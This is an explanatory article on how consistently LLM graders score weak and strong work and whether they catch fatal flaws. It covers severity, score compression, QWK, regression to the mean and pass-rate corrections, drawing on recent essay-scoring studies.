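# Do LLM graders hold weak and strong work to the same standard, and do they catch fatal flaws?

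## What do consistency and sensitivity mean for a grader?

An LLM grader is a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, instructed to score or judge a piece of work. Many researchers call it an "LLM judge" or an "autograder". LLM graders now mark essays, exam answers, research papers and grant proposals. AI developers also use them on the output of other models. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) divides that use into measuring a model's performance, supplying feedback to improve it, and producing or labelling data.

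An LLM grader does not get tired, so its users tend to expect it to be consistent. They also need it to be sensitive, meaning that it catches a fatal flaw in otherwise good work. Both terms need defining, especially "consistency", because people use it for at least three properties, and a grader can have one without the others.

### From submission to score

The submission is the work the grader marks, such as an essay, a proof, a program or another model's answer. The rubric is the written scoring guide, and each separate quality it covers is a criterion. The model receives the rubric and the submission in a prompt and returns text that contains a score.

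The set-up in Rangel and Davalos (2026), *Close in Order, Off in Scale*, is a simple example. The first message tells the model that it is an expert essay rater and must use only the rubric provided. The second contains the official rubric and the essay. The model must return a whole number from 1 to 6 and a short rationale in a fixed, machine-readable format. If the response doesn't follow the format, a program tries increasingly loose rules for finding the score, and finally looks for a single digit. The researchers exclude any essay that still has no score and count how many they exclude.

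*From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorts other grader designs by three choices. The grader can answer true or false on a criterion, or rate it from 0 to 10. It can give reasons before the verdict, after it or not at all. It can judge each criterion in a separate call or all of them at once. The order of reasons and verdict matters because a language model produces text from left to right, with each piece depending on what comes before it. Reasons can therefore improve or distort the score only if they come before it.

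Users can compute an LLM grader's final score in different ways. Some take it from the model's written answer, while others ignore that answer and use the probabilities the model assigned to each possible answer. Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues (2026) therefore ask users to report how they computed the score in *LLJ Cards*, a set of documentation guidelines for LLM graders.

So far the grader has scored one submission at a time, which the literature calls pointwise scoring. In pairwise grading, it sees two submissions and picks the better one. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) includes a typical pairwise prompt, with instructions to judge two answers to a user's question impartially, disregard their order and length, and output only a code for the first answer, the second or a tie. Pairwise grading has no scale, so the grader cannot be harsh or generous, and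 one whose standard shifts with quality might still pick the better of two essays every time. But its choice doesn't show whether the better essay is any good. The question of a fixed standard therefore applies to pointwise scoring, while a grader can miss a fatal flaw in either format.

A rubric can ask for one overall score or for a score on each criterion, and in the second case somebody has to combine the parts. Adding them up is common. Zhang and colleagues describe a weighted version from AI training, in which the grader marks each criterion as met or unmet:

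score = (sum of the weights of the criteria met) ÷ (sum of the positive weights)

A criterion that describes a defect can have a negative weight, which lowers the score when the defect is present. Without such a criterion, a submission can score well despite a fatal flaw. If ten criteria have equal positive weights, for example, a submission that fails only "the conclusion is correct" gets 0.9. Some rubrics guard against this with a gate, a rule that fails the whole submission if it fails one named criterion.

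### Three meanings of consistency

The narrowest meaning of consistency is repeatability, or how closely a grader's scores agree when it grades the same submission again. Scores can differ because a language model normally picks each piece of its output at random, with some options weighted more heavily than others, so the same prompt may produce a 6 today and a 7 tomorrow. A setting called temperature controls the amount of randomness. At zero, the model picks the most likely option each time, and its scores repeat exactly or almost exactly. Repeatability is therefore easy to obtain, and it is weak evidence of anything else. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, writes that a reproducible score demonstrates "consistency, not correctness". Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, points out that agreement across repeated runs of one prompt measures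 only the noise from this random sampling. Finding out whether the scores would hold up if the instructions were reworded requires testing different wordings.

People also call a grader consistent when it agrees with other raters, whether models or humans. Which kind of rater it agrees with matters a lot, because models that share a mistake can agree with one another perfectly. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) tests agreement among five LLM graders separately from agreement with human annotators.

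Agreement with humans is the more demanding test. Researchers compare a grader's score with a reference score, which usually comes from trained human raters and contains error of its own. *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of legal reasoning in German law, therefore also reports how reliable a single human reviewer is, and treats that as the upper limit for agreement between grader and human.

The third meaning is a fixed standard. Severity is how far a grader's scores lie below the reference scores on average; a grader whose scores lie above them is lenient. According to Eckes (2017), in *Rater effects*, specialists generally consider severity or leniency the most pervasive and damaging error that human raters make. A grader holds a fixed standard if its severity is the same for weak, middling and strong submissions. An examiner who takes one point off every submission holds a fixed standard,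 but an examiner who scores weak work too high and strong work too low does not, even if the errors cancel on average. Severity that varies in this way is called differential severity, and it is one of five rater effects that Myford and Wolfe (2003), in *Detecting and measuring rater effects using many-facet Rasch measurement*, teach researchers to look for.

Score compression is one form of it. The grader uses a narrower range of scores than the quality of the work warrants, so weak submissions score too high and strong ones too low. When the scores cluster around the middle of the scale, the literature on human raters calls this central tendency. Compression concerns scores across different submissions, unlike the halo effect, in which a grader's general impression of one submission influences its scores on separate criteria.

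### Fatal flaws and the two error rates

A fatal flaw is a defect serious enough that a submission should fail or have its grade capped, however good the rest of the work is. For example, an elegant, clearly written proof may rest on an invalid step, or a thorough treatment plan may contain a lethal dose.

The detection rate, or sensitivity, is the share of fatally flawed submissions that the grader catches. It means little without the false alarm rate, the share of sound submissions that the grader wrongly marks as flawed, because a grader that fails every submission has a perfect detection rate. Accuracy can't replace these two rates, because if 5 of 100 submissions are fatally flawed, a grader that passes all 100 is 95% accurate but catches none of the flawed ones.

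Papers use different names for these rates. Zhu uses false-accept and false-reject rates for single checklist items. The false-accept rate is one minus the detection rate, and the false-reject rate is the false alarm rate. Zhang and colleagues count a criterion that the response meets as the "positive" case, so a caught failure adds to the true *negative* rate in their tables. "Catches" is also ambiguous, because a grader may name the flaw in its reasons without changing the score, or lower the score without giving a reason. Experimenters have to decide which of these counts as catching the flaw.

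### Three graders and five submissions

Suppose five submissions deserve 2, 4, 6, 8 and 2 on a ten-point scale. The fifth would deserve an 8 if it didn't have a fatal flaw. Three graders mark all five submissions twice, and each grader's scores are the same both times.

| Submission | Deserved | Grader A | Grader B | Grader C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, weak | 2 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| 2, below average | 4 | 3 | 5 | 4 |
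| 3, above average | 6 | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| 4, strong | 8 | 7 | 6 | 8 |
| 5, strong with a fatal flaw | 2 | 1 | 4 | 8 |
| Average error | | −1.0 | +0.4 | +1.2 |
| Correlation with deserved scores | | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.47 |
| QWK | | 0.92 | 0.55 | 0.42 |

Repeatability is perfect for all three, so it separates none of them.

Grader A is severe but holds a fixed standard, since it scores every submission one point too low. It also catches the flaw, since it scores the fifth submission six points below the fourth, which is the correct difference.

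Grader B compresses its scores, rating the weakest work two points too high and the strongest two points too low. These errors partly cancel, so its average error is only 0.4 of a point, smaller than A's. Stretching B's scores back out would correct much of the problem, but B gives a 5 both to the submission that deserves a 4 and to the one that deserves a 6, and no conversion formula can separate identical scores. B does penalize the flaw, but too little, scoring the fifth submission two points below the fourth when the gap should be six.

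Grader C scores four of the five submissions correctly but misses the fatal flaw in the fifth, so its false alarm rate and its detection rate are both zero. Rescaling doesn't help here either, because an 8 from C may mean excellent work or work that ought to fail. C's scores are 1.2 points too high on average, but the whole error comes from the fifth submission, so subtracting 1.2 from every score would make the four correct ones wrong.

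### What correlation and QWK measure

Correlation measures whether two sets of scores rise and fall together. The usual version, Pearson's, is 1 when the points lie exactly on a rising straight line and 0 when there is no straight-line relation; Spearman's version uses only the rank order. Neither changes if a grader subtracts a point from every score or moves every score towards the middle by the same proportion. That is why A gets a perfect 1.00 and B a misleadingly high 0.96. *BenGER* cites this as a reason to report the average size of the errors alongside the correlation. It also reports agreement on pass or fail, because a high correlation does not guarantee it. For example, with a pass mark of 5, B passes a submission that deserves a 4.

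Quadratic weighted kappa, or QWK, is the standard measure in automated essay scoring. It asks how large the disagreements are compared with what chance would produce, and it counts each disagreement by its square. If the human score is 6, a grader that gives 5 incurs a penalty of 1 and a grader that gives 1 incurs a penalty of 25. Textbook definitions go through tables of observed and expected counts, but Vaughn and Justice (2015), in *On The Direct Maximization of Quadratic Weighted Kappa*, showed that these reduce to something simpler:

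QWK = 1 − (sum of squared differences) ÷ (the sum expected if the same scores were paired at random)

Grader A's five one-point differences add up to 5. Pairing A's scores with the deserved ones at random would give an average sum of 59.4, so A's kappa is 1 − 5/59.4, or 0.92. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means agreement worse than chance. *Evaluating Quadratic Weighted Kappa as the Standard Performance Metric* (Doewes, Kurdhi and Saxena, 2023) describes a convention that an automated scorer needs at least 0.70 against human scores to be acceptable.

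Severity lowers QWK, though not correlation. But as Sunkavalli observes, QWK doesn't measure severity. You can't tell from a QWK of 0.30 whether the grader is too harsh or too generous, or by how much. QWK doesn't identify the kind of error either. Rangel and Davalos warn that a grader that shifts every score and one that pulls every score towards the middle can get similar values, though subtracting a constant corrects only the first. With the five submissions, for example, a grader that added three points to every deserved score, on a scale long enough to allow it, would get 0.55, the same as B.

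QWK also depends on which scores are in the batch. In an example from Doewes and colleagues, one rater gives 1, 2, 3 and another gives 2, 1, 3, and QWK is 0.50. If both raters give the last item a 4 instead of a 3, they still agree on it, but QWK rises to 0.78. Albatarni and Elsayed (2026), in *Quadratic Weighted Kappa Is Not Enough for Evaluating Automated Essay Scoring Models*, add that QWK can be misleading when the dataset is small or when some scores are much more common than others. Five submissions are far too few to judge a real grader, though they are enough to illustrate the arithmetic.

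QWK's squared penalty is a problem for fatal flaws because, as *Beyond Holistic Scores* (2026) notes, it need not match what a rubric treats as serious. Grader C's six-point miss adds 36 to the penalty, the same as 36 one-point errors on sound essays. With only five submissions, that miss puts C last on both measures. In a larger set of a hundred sound submissions, 25 at each of the deserved scores 2, 4, 6 and 8, plus one strong submission with a fatal flaw, C's correlation rises to 0.96 if the graders behave as before. Its QWK is also 0.96, the highest of the three (A's is 0.91), even though its detection rate is still zero.

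## How can a moving standard be told from measurement error?

When essays are sorted by human score, an LLM grader can look lenient with weak work and severe with strong work partly because the human scores contain error. Rangel and Davalos compared 18 open-weight models with human raters on 1,000 American school essays, using a six-point scale. Essays with a human score of 1 received an average of 2.15 from the models, and essays with a human score of 6 received 4.00. Some of this apparent score compression is probably real, but a grader with no bias would produce a milder version of the same pattern.

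### Regression to the mean

Suppose a batch of essays averages 600 on a scale from 0 to 1000, and a rater gives some of them 300. Some of those essays deserve 200 and were graded too generously, while others deserve 400 and were graded too harshly. Essays that deserve 400 are usually more common because they are nearer the average, so the essays scored 300 deserve more than that on average. For the same reason, essays scored near the top of the scale deserve less than they got on average. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. Shanks (2016), in *Regressive research*, traces a series of mistaken findings in psychology to it. Measurement errors cancel out across a whole sample but not within a group selected by its noisy scores, and researchers had assumed that they cancel out in both.

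The size of the effect follows from a short derivation. Write the human score as h = q + e, where q is the essay's true quality and e is an error that averages zero and has nothing to do with q. The reliability of the scores, r, is the share of their variance that comes from true quality:

r = variance of q ÷ variance of h

The best straight line for predicting q from h has a slope equal to the covariance of q and h divided by the variance of h. Since e is unrelated to q, that covariance is just the variance of q, and the slope is r. The line passes through the mean score m, so:

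expected quality = m + r(h − m)

Brennan (2012), in *Regressed Score Estimates and Inconsistencies with Classical Test Theory*, attributes these estimates to Kelley and stresses that they assume a straight-line relation. Each essay's estimate is its own score when r is 1 and the mean when r is 0, since the scores then carry no information.

With r = 0.7 and m = 600, essays with a score of 300 have an expected quality of 600 + 0.7 × (−300) = 390, and essays with a score of 900 have an expected quality of 810. A grader that scored every essay at its true quality would therefore seem, on average, 90 points too generous to the first group and 90 points too harsh to the second.

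Medical researchers face the same problem when they test whether a patient's starting value predicts the later change. *Assessing the Relationship between the Baseline Value of a Continuous Variable* calls it mathematical coupling, because the starting value is also used to calculate the change. Here the human score is used to sort the essays and is also subtracted from the grader's score, so an error that pushes an essay into a higher group also makes the grader look harsher on it.

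The artefact can appear whichever measure is used for sorting. Shanks simulated 200 participants with scores on two weakly correlated measures. The lowest quarter on one measure averaged 1.31 standard deviations below the mean on that measure but only 0.34 below on the other. Sorting by the other measure reversed the pattern. Sorting essays by the LLM grader's score can therefore make the human raters appear to be the ones compressing their scores.

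Measurement error could account for about two-fifths of the pattern in Rangel and Davalos's data, both at the top of the scale and at the bottom. The human scores in their sample average 2.94, and the agreement between human raters on this dataset is 0.745 (measured by QWK). If we treat that figure as the reliability of the scores, essays with a human score of 6 have an expected quality of about 5.2, and essays with a 1 about 1.5. Error would then explain roughly 0.8 of the 2-point shortfall at the top and 0.5 of the 1.15-point excess at the bottom. This estimate is rough, since the top group contains only ten essays and error explains less if the published scores are more reliable than a single rater's.

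The estimate also depends on taking the reliability r and the mean m from the right population. Reliability is the share of the variance in scores that comes from true quality, so it falls when the essays are more alike, even if the raters are just as careful. If true quality has a variance of 70 and error a variance of 30, r is 0.7, but in a class with half the variance in quality it drops to 35 ÷ 65, or 0.54. In simulations by Zhu, a reliability coefficient for a grader with a constant error rate ranged from 0.01 to 0.68, depending only on how widely the answers varied. The mean matters too because, as Brennan points out, an examinee has one regressed score for each group they belong to. With r at 0.7, an essay that scores 300 has an expected quality of 390 in a population that averages 600, but 345 in one that averages 450.

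### Sorting by one rater and measuring against another

A second human rater removes the need for the formula. Sunkavalli sorted essays by rater 1's score, then measured how far the LLM grader's scores fell above or below rater 2's. Rater 1's errors still affect which essays land in which group, but rater 2's errors are unrelated to the sorting, so they average out within each group if there are enough essays. Rater 2's average is then a fair estimate of the average score the group deserves.

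The table continues the example with r = 0.7 and m = 600. The accurate grader always gives the deserved score, and the compressing grader keeps 60% of each essay's distance from the mean.

| Rater 1's score | Rater 2's average | Accurate grader's average | Compressing grader's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 390 | 390 | 474 |
| 600 | 600 | 600 | 600 |
| 900 | 810 | 810 | 726 |

Both graders seem to compress scores when measured against rater 1. The accurate grader is off by 90 points at each end, and the compressing grader is off by 174. When they are measured against rater 2, the accurate grader's error disappears and the compressing grader's falls to 84 points, which is its real error.

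The gap between the two human raters serves as a placebo comparison because it involves no LLM. If the gap between two people with the same training and rubric appears to change along the scale, the sorting has probably caused the change. In the table, rater 2 is 90 points above rater 1 at the bottom and 90 below at the top, the same bias that the accurate grader seemed to have. Sunkavalli instead subtracts rater 2 from rater 1, so sorting error makes the gap rise with quality, whereas a compressing grader's displacement from rater 2 falls with quality. The artefact therefore can't be mistaken for compression in this design. The compression finding passed this check on two of the four essay sets.

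The check needs separate scores from two raters, but many collections publish only one score for each piece of work. Sunkavalli could run the check only on the English essays, because the Brazilian exam essays in the same study came with a single pooled score.

This check also requires the raters' errors to be independent. If both raters overvalue long essays, rater 2 will repeat some of rater 1's mistakes, and a grader that ignores length will look as if it compresses scores. This may be happening in the data from Rangel and Davalos, where essay length has a rank correlation of 0.73 with human scores but typically only 0.42 with the models' scores. Longer essays may also be better, and a second rater with the same habits can't show whether they are.

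### Why pass rates mislead even with constant error rates

Many graders only pass or fail a submission, and their users report the share that passed. That share can have a bias that depends on the quality of the submissions, even if the reference is perfect and the grader treats every flawed submission alike.

Let t be the true share of sound submissions. The grader accepts flawed work with probability a and rejects sound work with probability b. The passes then consist of sound work that it accepts, (1 − b)t, and flawed work that it accepts, a(1 − t). Adding the two gives:

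expected pass rate = a + (1 − a − b)t

In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026) work through a case in which the grader passes 30% of flawed submissions (a = 0.3) and rejects 10% of sound ones (b = 0.1). If t is the share of submissions that are sound, the pass rate is 0.3 + 0.6t. The grader therefore passes 42% of a batch that is 20% sound and 87% of a batch that is 95% sound, which shrinks a 75-point difference to 45 points. The reported rate is too high when t is below 0.75 and too low when t is above it, because weak batches contain more flawed work to accept by mistake and strong batches contain more sound work to reject by mistake. In general, the crossover is at t = a ÷ (a + b), where the grader wrongly accepts as many submissions as it wrongly rejects.

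The same arithmetic applies to a checklist within one submission. Zhu had Claude Haiku 4.5 mark short science answers against ten required elements. The model credited an absent element 10.4% of the time and missed a present one only 0.1% of the time. At those rates, an answer with two of the ten elements gets about 0.8 of a point too much on average, and an answer with nine gets about 0.1 too much. Weak answers therefore get more inflated totals, even though the grader's error rates for single elements stay the same. A user who cares about totals still faces a moving standard, but it comes from the grader crediting absent elements and doesn't require any special leniency toward weak work.

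### Correcting the pass rate

If a and b are known, solving the formula for t removes the bias:

corrected rate = (observed pass rate − a) ÷ (1 − a − b)

In the example, an observed 42% becomes (0.42 − 0.3) ÷ 0.6, or 20%. Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Lee and colleagues apply it to LLM graders. To estimate a and b, they have people label a calibration set of submissions as sound or flawed, then check the grader's marks on the same set against those labels.

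Lee and colleagues' terms are easy to misread. They use "sensitivity" for the share of *correct* answers that the grader accepts, which is 1 − b, and "specificity" for the detection rate for flaws, which is 1 − a.

Estimating a and b adds uncertainty, and Lee and colleagues include it in their confidence interval. Leaving out some small-sample adjustments, the variance of the corrected rate is:

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − t)²a(1 − a)/f + t²b(1 − b)/s] ÷ (1 − a − b)²

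where p is the observed pass rate, n is the number of submissions in the batch, and f and s are the numbers of flawed and sound submissions in the calibration set. Take a batch of 1,000 that is half sound, with 100 calibration submissions of each type. The uncorrected pass rate is 60%, and the usual interval of about ±3 points around it misses the truth entirely. The corrected interval is centred near 50% but is about ±10 points wide. In 10,000 simulated repetitions at each true rate, Lee and colleagues found that their intervals contained the true rate about 95% of the time, while the uncorrected ones almost never did except at a few values of t.

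They also tested the method on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote for the better of two models' answers. With GPT-4.1-mini as the grader and 10% of the votes for calibration, the correction reduced the bias in the estimated win rates of all six models, but the intervals were still 18 to 27 points wide. The calibration votes could also have been used to estimate the win rates directly, without an LLM. None of the seven graders they assessed on this benchmark was accurate enough for the corrected estimate to have lower variance than this direct estimate.

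The correction matters more the further the true rate is from the crossover, the rate at which false matches and missed matches cancel out. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of reviews of papers from Nature-family journals, used GPT-5.4 to decide whether two reviewers had made the same criticism. GPT-5.4 correctly identified 87.1% of matching pairs and 96.8% of non-matching ones, which puts the crossover at about 20%. Pairs of AI reviewers had a raw match rate of around 20%, and the correction changed it by less than a percentage point. Pairs that included a human reviewer had raw rates of around 5 to 8%, and the correction lowers a raw rate of 5% to about 2%.

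No correction can recover information that is missing from the grader's output. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes an LLM grader that checked a commercial transaction agent and flagged nothing in a batch where human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. With zero flags, the correction formula gives an estimate of zero defects or fewer.

### When the error rates vary too

The correction allows the calibration set and the batch to contain different shares of sound work. Lee and colleagues consider this its main advantage over rival methods, several of which became biased in their simulations when the shares differed. The correction does assume that the grader is as likely to accept a flawed submission in one set as in the other, and likewise for a sound one. It also assumes that the human labels are correct.

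The assumption about behaviour is doubtful if quality affects how hard flaws are to see. A strong batch may contain subtle errors while the calibration set contains obvious ones. If the real acceptance rate for flawed work exceeds the calibrated a by d, the corrected rate is too high by d(1 − t) ÷ (1 − a − b). Suppose the calibration set gives a = 0.3, but the grader accepts half of the flawed work in a batch that is 50% sound. The raw pass rate is 70%, and the correction lowers it only to 67%. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) raises the same concern about content moderation, where error rates from a convenient validation set can mislead if the riskiest and most widely viewed items are also the hardest to label. The grader's errors were uneven even on Zhu's constructed answers, with 25 of its 85 mistakes falling on 5 of the 130 checklist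 lines.

Comparisons between models are affected most. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on biology questions with known answers. Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate. With Mistral Large as the grader, the raw pass rates put Gemma 12.7 points behind, and correcting both models with one shared pair of error rates put it 33 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero. The grader could hardly tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. One minus the sum of its two error rates (1 − a − b) was 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen. The correction divides by this quantity, so a small value magnifies any mismatch between the shared error rates and a model's own.

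Estimating separate error rates for each model removed the false confidence but left an interval from −64 to +53 points. Another method, which starts from the human-labelled average and uses the LLM's grades only to refine it, got the direction right but put Gemma's lead at 14.9 points. Fiedler recommends reporting 1 − a − b for each model, and the difference between them, before trusting any corrected comparison. Even a comparison with good diagnostics can be inconclusive. In *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026), one passed the preliminary checks and each side was corrected separately, but the interval for the difference still included zero.

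Another approach is to let the error rates vary within a batch. Lee and colleagues suggest dividing submissions into groups, such as short and long answers, and correcting each group separately. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) develop this into a full estimator in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*. They divide the submissions into equal-sized groups by the grader's confidence. Within each group, they find the failure rate and the two error rates that best fit the few submissions with human labels and the many with only an LLM verdict. These estimates are erratic when groups are small, so they restrict each error rate to a range that is plausible given the human labels. The overall failure rate is the weighted average of the groups' failure rates.

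The ranges add a little bias but reduce random variation. On a test of unsafe answers from Alpaca-7B, with Llama 3.3 70B as the grader, the grouped version cut the mean squared error by more than 30% when human labels were scarce, compared with about 9% for the version with one pair of error rates for the whole batch. But the groups are based on the grader's confidence, and the error rates are still constant within each group. If a grader is confidently wrong about subtle flaws in strong work, that work would be grouped with the easy cases.

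For graders that use a scale, Lee and colleagues replace a and b with a table that gives, for each deserved grade, the probability of every grade the LLM might award. The table can represent a moving standard directly because weak and strong work have their own error rates. They simulated 1,000 papers on a six-grade conference scale with a grader that favoured the middle grades. In the simulation, 250 papers deserved a "weak accept". The grader gave that grade to 312 papers on average, and the corrected count averaged 265. A six-grade table contains 30 independent probabilities, so rare grades need many human labels. Like the pass-rate formula, the correction estimates how many papers deserve each grade but doesn't identify which ones.

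## Do LLM graders hold weak and strong work to the same standard?

Most of the LLM graders that researchers have tested score weak work too generously relative to strong work. Error in the human scores explains only part of this pattern, which was absent from one set of essays and reversed in another. How severe or lenient a grader is on average is a separate matter, and varies with the model, the rubric and the kind of work.

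### Severity in twelve graders

Sunkavalli published an audit of LLM essay graders in August 2026 and fixed its hypotheses and methods before collecting data. The audit covers 2,377 essays in two languages. Of these, 977 are Portuguese practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national secondary-school exam. Evaluators on essay-correction websites had marked them on five competencies, for a total between 0 and 1,000. The other 1,400 come from four sets in ASAP, a collection of American school essays that the Hewlett Foundation released in 2012. Two trained raters scored each of these essays.

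Each grader scored every essay in its part of the study three times, so differences between graders' averages can't be due to one grader getting easier essays. Sonnet 4 scored only the Portuguese essays because its provider restricted access to it partway through the study.

| Grader | Correlation with human scores (Portuguese) | Average difference from human scores, Portuguese (points out of 1,000) | Average difference from human scores, English (% of score range) |
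|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.50 | +30 | −19.1 |
| Nova 2 Lite | 0.50 | −23 | −11.6 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.53 | −40 | −21.1 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.49 | −55 | −16.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.51 | −56 | −21.7 |
| Nova Pro | 0.51 | −63 | −16.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.51 | −101 | not tested |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.55 | −127 | −17.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.52 | −137 | −31.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.56 | −147 | −17.8 |
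| Nova Lite | 0.47 | −148 | −21.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.53 | −189 | −18.4 |

On the Portuguese essays, the most lenient and most severe graders are 219 points apart, yet all 12 correlations lie between 0.47 and 0.56. Someone choosing a grader by correlation would pick Opus 4.6, which scored the essays 147 points too low on average.

Trained human raters differ much less in severity than LLM graders do. On the English essays, the two human raters' average scores differed by no more than about 1% of the score range, while the LLM graders' averages spanned 15 to 33% of it. A range across 11 graders is bound to be wider than a gap between two people, so Sunkavalli also compared standard deviations. By that measure, the LLM graders' severity varied 8 to 15 times as much as the human raters'.

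Graders that look severe on the Portuguese essays may be accurate, because the human scores came from websites that published no details about their evaluators, who may have been generous. Generous human scores wouldn't explain the 219-point spread among the 12 graders, though, because moving the human scores up or down would shift every grader's measured severity equally. Randomness in the output doesn't explain the spread either, since each grader's average at temperature zero stayed within 9 points of its average at the normal setting.

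Rewording the rubric had more effect. It hardly changed the order of the graders from lenient to severe in Portuguese, where rank agreement with the original order was 0.89 (1 means identical), but in English the agreement was only 0.56. All of these scores came from responses of at most 100 tokens (word fragments), which left the model little room to reason before scoring. Graders that reason at length may behave differently.

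### Severity by quality

These averages don't show whether the graders held weak and strong essays to the same standard, so Sunkavalli divided the Portuguese essays into fifths by human score. On average, the graders scored the weakest fifth 62 points above the human scores and the strongest fifth 216 points below them. This analysis was exploratory, unlike the test of overall severity.

The 12 graders' scores were 88 points too low on average. If the graders had held all work to the same standard, their scores for each fifth of the work would have been about 88 points too low. Instead, the gap between their scores for the strongest and weakest fifths was 278 points smaller than in the human scores.

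Some of this must be regression to the mean. The human scores have a standard deviation of about 180 points, which would put the averages of the top and bottom fifths roughly 500 points apart. If the human scores had a reliability of 0.7, an accurate grader would appear to narrow that gap by 30%, or 150 points. Error in the human scores could account for the full 278-point narrowing only if their reliability were about 0.45. Nobody knows the actual reliability, and Sunkavalli treats the +62 and −216 as upper bounds on the true distortion.

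The English essays can be checked against a second rater, which gives a better answer. *Are Large Language Models Good Essay Graders?* (Kundu and Barbosa, 2024) describes the students and tasks behind each set. The table combines these descriptions with the audit's results for the median grader. A negative change means the grader became more severe as quality rose.

| ASAP set | Students and task | Change in grader's error from weak to strong essays | Share of score range |
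|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Grade 8, argument | −0.72 points | −14% |
| 2 | Grade 10, argument | no compression | |
| 7 | Grade 7, story | −3.28 points | −27% |
| 8 | Grade 10, story | +2.04 points | +8% |

Compression was real on sets 1 and 7, where all 11 graders showed it and the placebo comparison between the two human raters sloped in the opposite direction. On set 8, the median grader was harsher on weak essays than on strong ones.

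The type of writing doesn't explain the split, since the two sets with compression include one argument and one story, as do the two without. Both sets with compression come from the younger students, but that may be a coincidence, since there are only four sets and they also differ in their rubrics and scales. Still, the uniformity across graders suggests that compression depends at least as much on the essays and the rubric as on the model.

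### Eighteen open-weight models on a six-point scale

In November 2026, Rangel and Davalos found compression in a larger group of models. They used essays from ASAP 2.0, a newer collection of arguments that American students in grades 6 to 10 wrote about assigned texts. They tested 22 models, but the compression figures come from the 18 open-weight ones, which anyone can download and run.

These models gave a score of 2, 3 or 4 in 97% of cases, compared with 85% for the human raters. Human raters gave 72 essays a 5 or 6, but the median model gave only 3% of those essays a 5 or 6. Human raters gave 79 essays a 1, and the median model gave 8% of those the same score. Scores were compressed toward the middle in every model family, regardless of model size.

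Regression to the mean explains only about two-fifths of the models' average errors at the extremes. After accounting for it, the models still underrate essays with a human score of 6 by about 1.2 points and overrate essays with a 1 by about 0.65 points. Error in the human scores could explain these errors fully only if the scores' reliability were about 0.35 (based on the top scores) or 0.41 (based on the bottom scores), rather than 0.745.

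The spread of the scores provides a second test that doesn't require sorting the work by quality. The human scores have a reliability of 0.745, so the standard deviation of true quality is √0.745, or 0.86, times theirs. A perfectly accurate grader's scores would have that same spread, but the median model's spread was only 0.62 times that of the human scores. Random grading errors can't explain the shortfall because they would normally widen the spread.

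The human raters may share a bias towards long essays, and neither test rules this out. The median model graded the shortest fifth of essays 0.52 points higher than the human raters did and the longest fifth 0.78 points lower. Some of the apparent compression may therefore be a disagreement about length.

Compression is harder to establish on coarser scales. *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring* (Gayed, 2026) used a version of Google's Gemma to sort 12,100 essays from the TOEFL English test into low, medium and high bands. Gemma rated 42.3% of the low essays too high and put 27.0% of the high essays in the medium band. But low essays can only be misplaced upwards and high essays only downwards, so even unbiased random errors would produce this pattern. Better evidence of compression is that Gemma put 60.1% of all essays in the medium band, compared with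 54.3% under the test's official scores.

### The strongest models

The four proprietary models in Rangel and Davalos's study scored only the first 50 essays. Claude Fable 5.1 reached a QWK of 0.748, about the same as the agreement between human raters, and Claude Opus 5.5 reached 0.734. Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 4.5 reached 0.613 and 0.511. The best open-weight model on those essays, MiniMax-M2.7, reached 0.610.

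These results suggest that the strongest models score more like humans, but the uncertainty is large. The 95% interval is 0.59 to 0.85 for Fable 5.1 and 0.42 to 0.76 for MiniMax-M2.7.

They are even weaker evidence about a fixed standard. In the full sample, human graders gave 7% of essays a 5 or 6 and 8% a 1, so a typical batch of 50 would contain about four of each, too few to measure how a grader treats the strongest and weakest essays.

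### Scoring by trait

*LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska, 2026) tested three sizes of Llama 3.1 and two open-weight GPT-OSS models from OpenAI on nearly 40,000 essays from three collections. Essays in ASAP 2.0 have a single overall score. ELLIPSE and DREsS contain essays by learners of English, with separate scores from 1 to 5 for traits such as grammar and organisation. The paper tested each model with two prompts, one with the full rubric and one with little more than the scale and the names of any traits.

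Llama 3.1 70B agreed best with the human raters. With the full rubric on ASAP 2.0, its average score was only 0.05 points too low and its spread was 0.90 of the human spread, slightly wider than the 0.86 expected from a perfectly accurate grader. By these two measures, it appears neither to grade too severely nor to compress scores.

A wide spread isn't enough for a fixed standard, however, because the scores may vary for reasons unrelated to quality. What matters is how much the grader's score rises, on average, when the human score rises by one point. This slope follows from the published figures, since the definition of QWK can be rearranged to give:

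slope = QWK × (variance of grader's scores + variance of human scores + squared average difference) ÷ (2 × variance of human scores)

Llama 3.1 70B has a slope of about 0.55. An unbiased grader's slope would equal the reliability of the human scores, 0.745, so the model still favours weak essays relative to strong ones. With the shorter prompt, its slope falls to about 0.44 and the spread of its scores falls to 0.71 of the human spread. The two extreme averages from Rangel and Davalos, 2.15 and 4.00, imply a slope of about 0.37 for their 18 models. Longer instructions can therefore reduce compression, but a grader can use nearly the whole scale and still not hold weak and strong essays to the same standard.

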